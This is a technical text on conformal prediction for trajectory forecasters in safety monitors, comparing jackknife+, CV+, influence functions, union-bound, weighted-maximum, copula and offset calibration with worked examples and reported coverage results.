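The last layer of a forecaster is often linear. An engineer can train the layers below it on other data, freeze them, and refit only the last layer to the K recordings. Let φ(i) be the list of features that the frozen layers compute from the observed past of trajectory i, and let y(i) be one coordinate of its future. Ridge regression chooses the output weights θ that minimise

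Σ (y(i) − φ(i)·θ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. The optimal weights depend linearly on the outcomes. As the candidate y varies, each trajectory's error therefore has the form |a(i) + b(i)y|, with coefficients that the engineer can compute without retraining. Trajectory i and the new trajectory can change places in the ranking only where their two errors are equal, which happens for at most two values of y, apart from degenerate ties. Sorting these changepoints and checking the rank between them gives the exact region without a grid.

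The mean is the special case with one constant feature and λ = 0. In the example above, the changepoints are 0, 1, 5/3, 2, 3, 10/3, 4 and 5, and the ends of the interval are 0 and 5.

Because ridge regression is deterministic and symmetric, this method keeps the full 1 − δ guarantee as long as the features come from data other than the K recordings. It handles one coordinate at a time, so a region for the whole forecast still requires a way to combine 24 intervals.

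Tailor and colleagues test a version that trains a network on one part of the data, then fits a linearised form of it to the other part, which is also used for calibration. They used it to locate the faces of cats and dogs in 3,686 photographs by four coordinates. At a target of 90 per cent, the regions covered 91.3 per cent of cases, and their average volume was about 40 per cent of that of the split regions. On the Boston housing benchmark, which has 506 examples, the intervals were 23 per cent wider than the split ones. The gain thus depends on how well the frozen features suit the task.

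### Leaving out one recording or one fold

If the whole network must learn from the K recordings, cross-validation needs far fewer training runs than the full method. For each i, the engineer trains a predictor without trajectory i and records its error R(i) on that trajectory. The *jackknife* then trains a predictor on all K recordings and forms an interval that extends from its forecast by the p-th smallest of these errors on each side.

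The jackknife has no general coverage guarantee, because the recorded errors R(i) come from predictors trained on K − 1 trajectories, while the new error comes from one trained on K. Barber and colleagues construct an algorithm that is always less accurate with K examples than with K − 1, for which the jackknife's coverage drops to zero. Their *jackknife+* instead uses the forecasts x̂(−i) that all the leave-one-out predictors make for the new case. Its interval runs from the ⌊δ(K+1)⌋-th smallest of the values x̂(−i) − R(i) to the p-th smallest of the values x̂(−i) + R(i). *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) describes this change as restoring the symmetry.

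For the data 1, 2, 3 and 4, the leave-one-out means are 3, 8/3, 7/3 and 2, and the errors are 2, 2/3, 2/3 and 2. The largest sum of a mean and its error is 5, and the smallest difference is 0, so jackknife+ also gives [0, 5]. However, jackknife+ guarantees only 1 − 2δ coverage, which is 60 per cent here.

The factor 2 arises because the proof compares trajectories in pairs. It treats the new trajectory's future as known and, for each pair among the K + 1 trajectories, compares their errors under a predictor trained without either of them. Jackknife+ misses the true outcome only if the new trajectory has the larger error in at least (1−δ)(K+1) pairs. If one common predictor ranked all the trajectories, at most δ(K+1) of them could have the larger error that often. But each pair has its own predictor, so A can have a larger error than B, B a larger error than C, and C a larger error than A.

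Suppose s trajectories win that often. Each fails to win at most δ(K+1) − 1 of its pairings, and at least one trajectory fails to win in each of the s(s−1)/2 pairings among them. So (s−1)/2 ≤ δ(K+1) − 1, which gives s < 2δ(K+1). By exchangeability, the new trajectory is one of these s with probability below 2δ.

Since the proof only compares errors, it also works for positions in the plane. The monitor draws a disc of radius R(i) around each forecast x̂(−i) and keeps the points that lie outside fewer than (1−δ)(K+1) of the discs.

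Barber and colleagues prove that the factor 2 cannot be removed in general, but jackknife+ usually covers close to 1 − δ in practice, which they explain by stability. If leaving out one training example moves the new forecast by more than ε with probability at most ν, then extending the interval by 2ε at both ends guarantees coverage of at least 1 − δ − 4√ν. The forecasts must be very stable for this bound to be close to 1 − δ, since even ν = 0.0001 lowers the guaranteed coverage by four percentage points.

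A more conservative variant, *jackknife-minmax*, extends the range between the lowest and highest leave-one-out forecasts by the p-th smallest error on each side. It guarantees coverage of at least 1 − δ, but its intervals are generally too wide.

*CV+* saves computation by leaving out a whole group, or fold, of recordings at a time. With m folds it needs m training runs, and its guarantee is

1 − 2δ − min{2(1 − 1/m)/(K/m + 1), (1 − m/K)/(m + 1)}.

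For 200 recordings, ten folds and δ = 0.05, this is about 81 per cent (own calculation). As with a split, all windows from one recording belong in the same fold. The table applies each method to the four numbers with δ = 0.2 (own calculation).

| Method | Training runs | Proven coverage | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of a single fit | 1 | none | [1, 4] |
| Split, two and two | 1 | 1 − δ | infinite |
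| Full conformal | one per candidate | 1 − δ | [0, 5] |
| Jackknife | K + 1 | none | [0.5, 4.5] |
| Jackknife+ | K | 1 − 2δ | [0, 5] |
| Jackknife-minmax | K | 1 − δ | [0, 5] |
| CV+ with two folds | 2 | 1 − 2δ, less the term above | [−1, 6] |

CV+ divides the data two and two, as the split does, but uses each half once for training and once for scoring, so it obtains four scores instead of two. In operation, the monitor has to run all m networks for every forecast, or all K with jackknife+.

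### Estimating the refit instead of running it

An influence function estimates how a network's trained weights would change if an example joined or left the training set. Let g be the gradient of the loss on that example and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Adding the example shifts the weights by roughly −H⁻¹g, and removing it shifts them by roughly +H⁻¹g. The engineer trains the network once and computes these shifts instead of retraining.

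Abad, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) apply this to classifiers in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions*. They prove that the approximation approaches full conformal prediction as the training set grows, and report that with 1,000 training points the two methods' p-values differ by less than 0.001. If that held in every case, coverage would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point (own calculation), but they measured the difference only on particular datasets. The model was actually trained on the recorded examples, while the candidate's effect on the weights is only estimated, so the symmetry behind the guarantee holds only approximately.

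Tailor and colleagues extend the idea to regression by linearising the trained network, which again gives errors of the form |a(i) + b(i)y| and removes the need for a grid. Their 90 per cent intervals were 38 per cent narrower than split intervals on a yacht benchmark with 308 examples, and 25 per cent narrower on an energy benchmark with 768. Coverage was 87.4 and 88.3 per cent respectively. They count both as valid because their test allows for the normal spread of coverage between calibration sets, but each average is about five reported standard errors below the target. On a protein benchmark with 45,730 examples, coverage was 87.5 per cent and failed the test.

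These networks had only 50 units per layer. The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights, so larger networks need a further approximation, such as one restricted to the last layer. *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) proves coverage for an approximation based on influence functions, and notes that the regions of Abad and colleagues and of Tailor and colleagues have no such guarantee. However, its proof is for kernel methods, whose fitting problems are much simpler than an LSTM's.

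*Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) combines influence functions with jackknife+ for recurrent networks. The method removes blocks of data instead of single time steps because neighbouring steps are dependent. A block is either a whole sequence or the same stretch of time in every sequence. The second kind suits datasets with a few long recordings. To avoid inverting the Hessian H, the method approximates H⁻¹g, where g is a loss gradient, from randomly sampled sequences. The computation this takes grows linearly with the number of weights.

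Their theorem guarantees 1 − 2δ coverage at each time step separately. It assumes exact retraining and blocks long enough that the data before and after each one are independent. They run the influence-function version, which has no guarantee. Each block in their experiments spans a full sequence, so the results do not test removing shorter stretches.

Alaa and van der Schaar first trained a recurrent network on 1,000 simulated sequences of ten steps. Their intervals reached the 90 per cent coverage target at every noise level, while those from a dropout network fell short when the noise was strong. They then used 5,833 sequences from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to forecast the next day's white blood cell count for patients on antibiotics. Their intervals had 94.4 per cent coverage, compared with 83.6 per cent for a network trained to output quantiles and 49.2 per cent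 for dropout.

However, the average interval was 13.2 units long, more than twice as wide as the normal range for this count (4 to 10). When the upper limit was used to predict abnormally high counts, 48 per cent of the alarms were correct, compared with 50 per cent for the dropout intervals, which missed half the true values. The method considerably improved coverage on these patients but hardly improved the warnings.

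### Choosing a method

Splitting the data into training and calibration sets is the sensible default for a monitor with several thousand independent recordings. Holding back 1,000 of them barely weakens the predictor, and only one network has to run on board. Splitting also allows a binomial calculation of the margin for an unlucky calibration set. That calculation doesn't apply after refitting or cross-validation, because the scores then share training data.

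With a few dozen to a few hundred recordings, a ridge output layer on frozen features is the most attractive option because it keeps the 1 − δ guarantee and takes little computation. The engineer needs a network trained on similar scenes and must be sure that these recordings weren't used to train it. Full conformal prediction with retraining is practical only when each fit takes a fraction of a second and there are few candidates.

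If no such features exist, CV+ with five or ten folds is practical for most networks, and jackknife+ for small ones. Both methods leave more recordings for training than a split does, but they don't lower the minimum number needed. To prove 95 per cent coverage with jackknife+, the engineer has to set δ to 0.025, and the interval is then finite only with at least 39 recordings. Splitting the same 39 into 20 for training and 19 for calibration also proves 95 per cent coverage, but the predictor then learns from 20 recordings instead of 38.

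Influence functions are useful during development, when an engineer wants to compare many designs without retraining each one. A safety case that relied on them would need a separate coverage check on held-out recordings, although the method was meant to avoid holding recordings out.

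## Covering every step of the forecast at once

A monitor that checks whether an aircraft will stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds needs a region that contains the true path at all 200 forecast steps. Calibrating each step separately at 95 per cent gives a much weaker guarantee, because the path leaves the region if it misses at any step. If misses at different steps were independent, the whole path would stay inside with probability 0.95^H, where H is the number of steps. That is 54 per cent for 12 steps, 36 per cent for 20 and about one in 28,500 for 200 (own calculation).

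Forecast errors at different steps are usually dependent, which makes whole paths more likely to stay inside their intervals than if the errors were independent. A pedestrian who is far from the forecast at step 10 is probably still far from it at step 11, so the misses concentrate on a few paths. Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, measured how often whole paths stayed inside intervals calibrated at 90 per cent for each step. For ten-step forecasts of brain-wave recordings (EEG), 59.4 per cent did, compared with the 35 per cent expected under independence. For 50-day forecasts of COVID-19 cases in UK districts, 55.5 per cent did, compared with an expected 0.5 per cent. Both results are still far below 90 per cent.

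### Dividing the failure probability among the steps

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each step at δ/H instead of δ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(miss at some step) ≤ P(miss at step 1) + … + P(miss at step H) ≤ H · δ/H = δ.

This inequality is the union bound, and the division by H is called the Bonferroni correction. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes that the correction requires no assumption about how the steps depend on one another. Each step has its own radius, so the region can widen as errors grow along the forecast.

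Using δ/H for each step requires more calibration data. Substituting it for δ in the earlier formula for the smallest usable calibration set gives K ≥ H/δ − 1. For δ = 0.05, the minimum is as follows (own calculation).

| Forecast steps H | Failure probability per step | Minimum K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 239 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 399 |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 3,999 |

With fewer trajectories, every radius is infinite. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) gives essentially the same condition and concludes that it is unclear how to apply the correction to long series. The last row matters for the F-16 monitor because Cleaveland and colleagues list that study among those that relied on the union bound.

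Stankevičiūtė and her co-authors applied the correction to LSTMs. They first tested it on simulated series with 15 observed and five future steps, using 1,000 series for training and another 1,000 for calibration. At a target of 90 per cent, the intervals contained 90.6 to 94.6 per cent of whole paths, depending on the noise. Intervals from a network trained to output quantiles contained 57 to 67 per cent, and those from a dropout network contained at most 6 per cent. Alaa and van der Schaar's blockwise jackknife reached at least 97 per cent, but its intervals were usually wider, in one setting six times as wide.

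They then used three real datasets. The table gives the share of whole paths inside the intervals, with the average interval width in brackets.

| Data | Steps | Union bound | Quantile network | Dropout network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 | 94.0% (20.6) | 89.3% (16.2) | 40.2% (3.6) |
| EEG | 10 | 96.5% (61.9) | 48.0% (21.4) | 3.3% (7.4) |
| COVID-19 cases | 50 | 89.7% (734) | 15.0% (137) | 0.0% (61) |

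The comparison is somewhat unfair to the quantile network, which learns an interval for each step separately. A fairer comparison is between its 48.0 per cent on the EEG data and the 59.4 per cent that conformal intervals reached without the correction. Calibration still helps, but much of the remaining gain comes from widening every interval.

The COVID-19 result has a more serious problem, which is that it rests on too few calibration series. With δ = 0.1 and 50 steps, the union bound requires at least 499, and Stankevičiūtė and colleagues had 100. Their formula selects the 101st smallest of 100 errors, which does not exist, so the intervals should have been infinite. The finite widths suggest that the software used the largest available error instead. In that case each step can miss with probability 1/101, and the union bound guarantees only 1 − 50/101, or about 50 per cent, coverage for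 the whole path (own calculation). The measured coverage of 89.7 per cent is encouraging for these districts, but the method did not guarantee 90 per cent.

With enough data, the union bound tends to be conservative, covering whole paths more often than the 95 per cent target. If errors at 20 steps were independent, calibrating each step at 99.75 per cent would cover the whole path with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95.1 per cent, which is very close to the target. If all the misses fell on the same paths, coverage would be 99.75 per cent (own calculation). Real trajectories are often closer to the second case.

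How much this widens the region depends on how common large errors are. For bell-shaped errors, raising coverage from 95 to 99.75 per cent multiplies the radius by about 1.5. If the chance of an error larger than r falls only as 1/r², the same increase multiplies the radius by √20, or about 4.5 (own calculation).

### One score for the whole path

The score from the first aircraft example, a trajectory's largest error at any step, makes the union bound unnecessary:

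R = max(R₁, …, R_H).

If R is at most C, the error is at most C at every step. The single-step procedure applies to R unchanged, so 19 trajectories are enough for 95 per cent coverage whether H is 2 or 200. The Beta law and the binomial margin also apply when the trajectories are independent.

However, C is the same at every step. A pedestrian forecast may err by 10 centimetres after an eighth of a second and by a metre after two and a half seconds. The maximum error then almost always comes from the last steps, so C is about a metre, and the monitor draws a disc of that radius around the first forecast position too. A car passing close to the pedestrian would get a warning of a collision in the next eighth of a second, even though the forecast almost rules one out.

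Cleaveland and colleagues therefore weight the errors before taking the maximum:

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_H R_H).

The condition R ≤ C now means that the error at each step h is at most C/α_h. A larger weight gives a smaller radius, so early steps should generally have larger weights than late ones.

Cleaveland and colleagues set aside part of the calibration data and choose the weights that minimise the (1−δ) quantile of R on it. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, since otherwise setting them all to zero would make every score zero. They prove that the best weights are all positive if no recorded error is zero.

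The calculation has two awkward parts, the maximum and the quantile. H inequalities, one for each step, replace the maximum by requiring the score R to be at least α_h R_h. They also allow R to exceed the maximum, but raising a score never lowers the quantile, so the smallest achievable quantile stays the same.

The quantile is the number q that minimises a weighted sum of distances to the scores, where scores above q have weight 1 − δ and scores below it have weight δ. Cleaveland and colleagues replace this inner minimisation problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. Some of these conditions, called complementarity constraints, require at least one of two non-negative quantities to be zero. Everything else is linear, so the result is a linear complementarity program.

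The second part of the calibration data is used to compute C. Its trajectories were not used to choose the weights, so their scores are exchangeable with the score of a new trajectory. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − δ even with poor weights, which only make the region larger.

### An example with three steps

Suppose δ = 0.2 and an engineer has nine recordings. She uses five (A1 to A5) to choose the weights and four (B1 to B4) to calibrate. The errors are invented and given in metres.

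| Recording | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Largest error | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

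The 80 per cent quantile of five scores is the fourth smallest, so the optimisation can ignore one recording, and A5 is the best one to ignore. The largest errors among the other four are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres, and the best weights are proportional to their reciprocals, 5, 2 and 1. Dividing these weights by 8 would make them add up to 1, but it would also divide C by 8, so the radii would stay the same.

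For the four B recordings, p = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so C is the largest weighted score, 1.2. The radii are 1.2/5 = 0.24 metres, 1.2/2 = 0.6 metres and 1.2/1 = 1.2 metres.

With equal weights, she could calibrate on all nine recordings. The eighth-smallest of their largest errors is 1.1 metres, which would be the radius at every step. The weighted region is slightly larger at step 3 but much smaller at step 1, and its three discs have a total area of 5.8 square metres, compared with 11.4 for equal weights. The union bound needs at least 14 recordings here, so with nine its region is infinite.

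The table also shows why the B recordings are necessary. The weights fit the first four A recordings so closely that each scores exactly 1.0. If the engineer had stopped there and used radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres, two of the four B recordings would have left the region.

### Pedestrians and aircraft

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the weighted score on simulated pedestrians, using a recurrent network that forecasts 20 positions over 2.5 seconds. Of the 1,291 trajectories, they used 50 to choose the weights, 596 to calibrate and 645 to measure coverage. Across 100 random splits of the data, the regions contained 95.6 per cent of whole paths on average, against a target of 95 per cent. Regions built with the union bound contained 99.5 per cent and were significantly larger.

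For the F-16, an LSTM predicted the altitude at 25 steps over 2.5 seconds. Of the 1,000 calibration trajectories, 100, 200 or 400 were used to set the weights and the rest to set the threshold. Average coverage was 95.3 per cent in each case, compared with 99.3 per cent for the union bound. Using more trajectories for the weights made the region slightly smaller but left fewer for the threshold, and the standard deviation of coverage rose from 0.77 percentage points with 100 to 0.95 with 400 (own calculation from the reported variances).

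The weighted score reduced the region more for pedestrians than for aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues suspect that the pedestrian errors have longer tails, and their plots of the error quantiles support this. The union bound uses a higher quantile of the errors, so a few very bad forecasts affect it more.

The weighted maximum has since been used beyond forecasting. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train controllers and verify their safety over several steps. They use the weighted maximum because they consider the union bound overly conservative.

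Each of these guarantees covers a single forecast made at a fixed time. A monitor that forecasts ten times a second makes 600 forecasts a minute, and the probability that at least one of them misses can be much larger than δ. If every forecast has to hold, the engineer can take the maximum over forecast times as well as steps, which still gives one score per recording.

### Calibrating with a copula

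A copula describes how several random quantities depend on one another, separately from how large each one is. Let F_h(r) be the probability that the error at step h is at most r. Then F_h(R_h) expresses an error as a rank between 0 and 1, and the copula is the function

G(u₁, …, u_H) = P(F₁(R₁) ≤ u₁, …, F_H(R_H) ≤ u_H).

The copula G of the prediction errors gives the probability that the whole path stays inside the prediction regions when step h has coverage u_h. G is the product of the u_h if the errors are independent, and the smallest u_h if they all rise and fall together. The union bound gives the worst-case probability over all copulas, so an engineer who estimates G from data can usually choose smaller regions.

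Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, do this with two calibration sets. They estimate each F_h from the first set. They then convert the errors in the second set to ranks and estimate G(u) as the share of trajectories whose ranks are below u at every step, counting one extra trajectory with infinite errors. Next, they search numerically for the levels u with the smallest sum that satisfy G(u) ≥ 1 − δ. The radius at step h is the error that corresponds to u_h under F_h.

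The method was tested on Argoverse, a collection of recorded city traffic, with a network that forecasts vehicle positions at 30 steps over three seconds. For a target of 90 per cent, 90.2 per cent of the paths stayed inside its regions, compared with 98.8 per cent for the union bound. The average area was 68 per cent smaller, at 126.8 instead of 396.9. If all discs shrink equally, their radius falls by about 44 per cent (own calculation). The union-bound regions were wide enough to cover every lane of the road, so they were useless for deciding whether another car would change lane.

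For simulated drones over ten steps, coverage was 90.0 per cent and the volume was 17.1, compared with 91.6 per cent and 32.2 for the union bound. In a simulation of interacting particles, the advantage grew with the horizon, with an area 30 per cent smaller at 20 steps and more than 50 per cent smaller at 25.

Sun and Yu state that the method suits only problems with plenty of calibration data. One of their three trials on the COVID-19 series, with 50 trajectories in each calibration set, fell below the target. They attribute this to the randomness of estimates from so few series, but the method itself also contributes.

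Their theorem states that coverage is at least 1 − δ for any u that satisfies the condition on G. But the rank argument needs a single ranking fixed in advance, and the search fits H separate levels to the same trajectories that are used to confirm them. Suppose there are two steps with independent errors, the first set is so large that F₁ and F₂ are practically exact, and the second set has 19 trajectories, with δ = 0.05. All 19 must then lie inside, so the search puts each radius just above the largest of the 19 errors at that step. A new trajectory stays below each radius with probability 19/20, and below both with probability (19/20)², or 90.25 per cent. With 12 independent steps, the probability of staying below every radius would be 54 per cent (own calculation).

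The loss shrinks as the second set grows, which is consistent with the good results on larger datasets. An engineer can remove the loss by keeping the radii from the search fixed and calibrating one multiplier for all of them on fresh trajectories. The method then becomes a weighted maximum whose weights come from a copula.

### Offsets instead of weights

Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, subtract an offset from each error instead of multiplying it by a weight:

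R = max(R₁ − r₁, …, R_H − r_H).

The radius at step h is then r_h + C. The offsets r_h come from a first calibration set and C from a second, so the proof of coverage is the same as for weights. C can be negative, which makes each radius smaller than r_h.

One method chooses the offsets directly as radii. Each trajectory in the first set gets a variable that is 1 if it must lie inside the region and 0 if it may lie outside. The optimisation finds the smallest sum of radii for which the required number of trajectories lie inside. This is a mixed-integer linear program because some variables can only be 0 or 1, and such programs can take very long to solve.

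Pang and Margellos shorten it by fixing many of these variables in advance. If p trajectories must lie inside, the radius at each step has to be at least the p-th smallest error at that step. Any trajectory whose errors never exceed these values is therefore inside in any solution. A quick heuristic also finds one set of radii that meets the requirement. A trajectory whose error exceeds the heuristic's radius at every step must lie outside, because including it would make the sum of the radii larger than the heuristic's sum.

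Minimising the sum of radii gives a different region from Cleaveland's objective, which minimises the quantile C. With weights that add up to 1, C equals 1/(1/r₁ + … + 1/r_H), where r_h is now the radius that the weights give on the first set. Minimising C is therefore the same as minimising the harmonic mean of the radii (own calculation), which depends mostly on the smallest values. Reducing a radius from 0.2 to 0.1 metres raises the sum of reciprocals by 5, while reducing one from 1.0 to 0.9 metres raises it by 0.11. Minimising C therefore keeps early regions tight, even when this makes late ones considerably larger.

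The two scores also correct the radii differently in the second stage. In the three-step example, suppose the offsets have to contain four of the five A recordings, as the weights did, which makes them 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres. The B recordings give C = 0.1, so the radii are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 metres, compared with 0.24, 0.6 and 1.2 metres for the weighted score. The offset score adds 10 centimetres at every step, while the weighted score enlarges every radius by 20 per cent, so its largest increase is at the last step.

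On four datasets, the offset regions were 14 to 17 per cent smaller than the weighted ones, averaged over ten confidence levels from 50 to 95 per cent. On one particle dataset, finding the offsets took 0.12 seconds on average, while finding the weights took more than 9,000 seconds and sometimes reached the time limit. Cleaveland and colleagues had needed only 0.2 seconds to find the weights for their pedestrian data from the same number of trajectories, so the time depends heavily on the data. On the drone data, both methods finished in a fraction of a second.

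### Scales from the training errors

A third way of setting the weights needs no second calibration set. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, use it in a system that parks a car, or a tractor with a trailer, from overhead camera images. A world model forecasts the outcome of each candidate sequence of steering and speed commands, and a second network converts this into positions and headings. The score is the largest normalised error over all steps h and coordinates d:

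R = max over h and d of |error(h, d)| / σ(h, d).

Each scale σ(h, d) is the largest error in the training data at step h in coordinate d. Dividing errors by these scales makes metres and angles comparable and prevents late steps from dominating. In operation, the system surrounds the forecast path with a tube that extends by C · σ(h, d) in each coordinate d at each step h.

Training errors may be smaller than errors on new trajectories, but this doesn't affect coverage, because the engineer fixes the scales before calibration and C grows to compensate. The tube becomes unnecessarily large only if the relative sizes of the training errors across steps don't match those on new trajectories, for instance because of one extreme training error at an early step.

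All the calibration data can therefore be used to set the threshold. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories for 95 per cent coverage. For the car in the simpler of their two simulators, the score combines errors in three coordinates over 32 steps of 0.2 seconds, or 96 errors in total. A union bound over all of them would need 1,919 trajectories for the same coverage (own calculation).

A separate safety check, the shield, accepts a plan only if every position in the tube is safe and the vehicle can still stop safely afterwards. In the simpler simulator, the full system parked the car in 84.4 per cent of trials and the trailer in 82.3 per cent. In a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park, it succeeded in 99.0 per cent. There were no collisions or other violations in 288 trials. When the shield checked only the forecast path, success fell to 78.1, 72.9 and 97.9 per cent, and violations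 occurred in the simpler simulator. The tube is particularly useful for the trailer, because a small error in the angle between the two vehicles can put the trailer's rear end far from its forecast position.

The coverage proof applies to one plan from the same source as the calibration data, which came from recorded manoeuvres by an expert or a controller. But the planner compares 160 to 640 candidates in each of six or seven rounds and prefers those with good forecasts, so it may select a plan because that plan's forecast is too optimistic. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all candidates, and that the selected plan must itself satisfy the exchangeability assumption. The tube also doesn't cover errors in the obstacle map, or positions between the ends of the 0.2-second steps. The 288 trials without a violation are good evidence that the complete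 system works in these car parks, but they are still compatible with a violation rate of about 1 per cent (own calculation, at 95 per cent confidence).

### Data, region size and computation

Pang and Margellos compared the union bound, the weighted maximum, the copula method and their own offsets on the same data, using 50 random splits into calibration and test sets. The table shows the total region size for a 95 per cent coverage target, with measured coverage in brackets. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

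| Method | Particles: 25 steps, 500 trajectories | Drones: 10 steps, 200 trajectories | COVID-19: 50 steps, 160 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 8.41 (97.6%) | 14.95 (100.0%) | 165.4 (92.8%) |
| Copula | 6.46 (93.4%) | 12.74 (95.6%) | 116.5 (81.4%) |
| Weighted maximum | 6.41 (95.5%) | 11.91 (95.2%) | 220.4 (96.0%) |
| Offsets | 5.60 (95.6%) | 11.22 (95.5%) | 186.2 (96.4%) |

In the COVID-19 column, the two smallest regions miss the target coverage. The union bound would need 999 series there, and its intervals had the same width at targets of 85, 90 and 95 per cent, as would be expected if the software always used the largest recorded error. The copula method had only 80 series in its second set for 50 steps, and its coverage of 81.4 per cent shows how far coverage can fall when many levels are fitted to the same data used to certify them.

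The union bound needs H/δ − 1 trajectories, while the other methods need at least (1−δ)/δ for the threshold, regardless of the number of steps. The copula method also needs enough trajectories in its first set to estimate high quantiles at each step. When errors are nearly independent, those quantiles approach the 1 − δ/H level, so the first set must be about as large as for the union bound (own calculation). The weighted maximum and the offsets also need a first set, but a small one only makes the region less efficient. Scales from training errors require no trajectories beyond the calibration set.

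As with a single threshold, all this computation happens before deployment. Computing the weights may take hours, but the rest is faster. The union bound requires H sorts, computing the scales requires one pass through the training errors, and computing the offsets took at most 0.14 seconds on average at a target of 90 per cent.

For a monitor with several hundred recordings or more, offsets are the best of these methods, although the evidence that they produce smaller regions comes from their inventors and four modest datasets. With fewer than about a hundred recordings, taking the scales from the training errors is better because it leaves every calibration trajectory for the threshold. The union bound is still useful when no recording spans the whole horizon, because it requires only the errors at each step. An engineer can calibrate the first second on many short recordings and the later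 steps on fewer long ones, provided that each set is exchangeable with the trajectories in operation.

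## Regions that fit the situation

Suppose 90 per cent of the cars at a junction go straight and 10 per cent turn, and the calibrated regions contain 99 per cent of the straight paths but only 59 per cent of the turning ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, as intended. But out of 1,000 cars, the regions miss 9 that go straight and 41 that turn. If only the turning cars cross a cycle path, about four in five misses happen where a cyclist could be hurt.

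The marginal guarantee allows even worse failures. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of all patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, a monitor calibrated for 90 per cent coverage could miss every turn at the junction.

A single threshold C tends to produce this pattern because it gives easy and hard forecasts the same radius. The radius should therefore depend on the situation, but every method is limited in what it can guarantee about a single situation.

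### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, the regions would have full conditional coverage, meaning that for almost every observed past x, the region would contain the true future with probability at least 1 − δ given x, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every past, except those that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

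The proof compares two worlds that differ only after a small set of pasts around the current one. A past from this set occurs once in ten million trajectories, and in the second world it is followed by an absurd value of the quantity being forecast, such as an altitude of a million metres. If a monitor has 1,000 recordings, the chance that they include such a past is about 0.01 per cent (own calculation), so the method almost always receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same region. In the second world, the region must contain the absurd value with probability 1 − δ, so it must also contain it in the first world with nearly that probability. The same argument works for every other absurd value. Adding up these probabilities over all possible values gives the expected length of the region, which is therefore infinite.

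A method that assumes nothing about the distribution cannot exclude the second world, though nobody expects it to exist. An engineer can exclude it by assuming that similar pasts have similar futures. Under such smoothness assumptions, some methods approach conditional coverage as the number of recordings grows, but they do not guarantee it for a given K. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results even for intervals that only have to contain the conditional mean or median.

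A monitor that has watched a pedestrian for two seconds at ten steps a second has 40 coordinates, and no recorded past will match all of them exactly. Rounding each coordinate to one of ten values makes exact matches possible, but there are then 10⁴⁰ different pasts, and each needs 19 recordings of its own for 95 per cent coverage. The monitor can therefore guarantee 95 per cent coverage only across a wider group of situations, not for the exact past it has observed.

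Barber and colleagues ask whether a method could at least keep the failure rate at or below δ in every group of pasts that makes up a share g or more of all cases. Calibrating at the stricter failure probability gδ achieves this, because a group of that size with a failure rate above δ would by itself push the overall failure rate above gδ. For δ = 0.05 and g = 0.1, marginal coverage must be 99.5 per cent. This takes 199 recordings instead of 19 and, with bell-shaped errors, makes the region 43 per cent wider (own calculation).

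They prove that hardly anything better exists. Let L(q) be the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage q when the distribution is known. If pasts are continuous, any method that covers all these groups has an average length of at least

min over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − δ)/(1 − cδ) · L(1 − cgδ).

For δ = 0.05 and g = 0.1, this is at least 95 per cent of L(0.995) (own calculation).

The bound is so high because "every group" includes very contrived groups. Each past is unique, so a list of pasts can pick out exactly the trajectories that had extreme futures. The proof draws a huge pool of trajectories from the original distribution and treats the pool as a distribution itself. Within the pool, the extreme trajectories are a group defined by their pasts, so the method has to cover them. Sampling from the pool is almost indistinguishable from sampling from the original distribution,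 so the method has to cover extreme futures under the original distribution too.

A monitor does not need to cover such contrived groups. An engineer can instead adjust the radius to the expected difficulty of each forecast, which gives no guarantee for each situation, or obtain a guarantee for a few groups chosen in advance.

### Dividing errors by their expected size

The simplest way to vary the radius is to divide each error by a learned scale σ:

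R = ‖x(t+h) − x̂(t+h)‖ / σ(past).

Here σ is a function, often a second network, fitted to the training data to predict how large the error is likely to be after a given past. An error of 1.2 metres where σ is 0.5 metres scores 2.4, while an error of 3 metres where σ is 2 metres scores 1.5. The engineer calibrates C on these scores as usual, and the monitor draws a region of radius C · σ(past).

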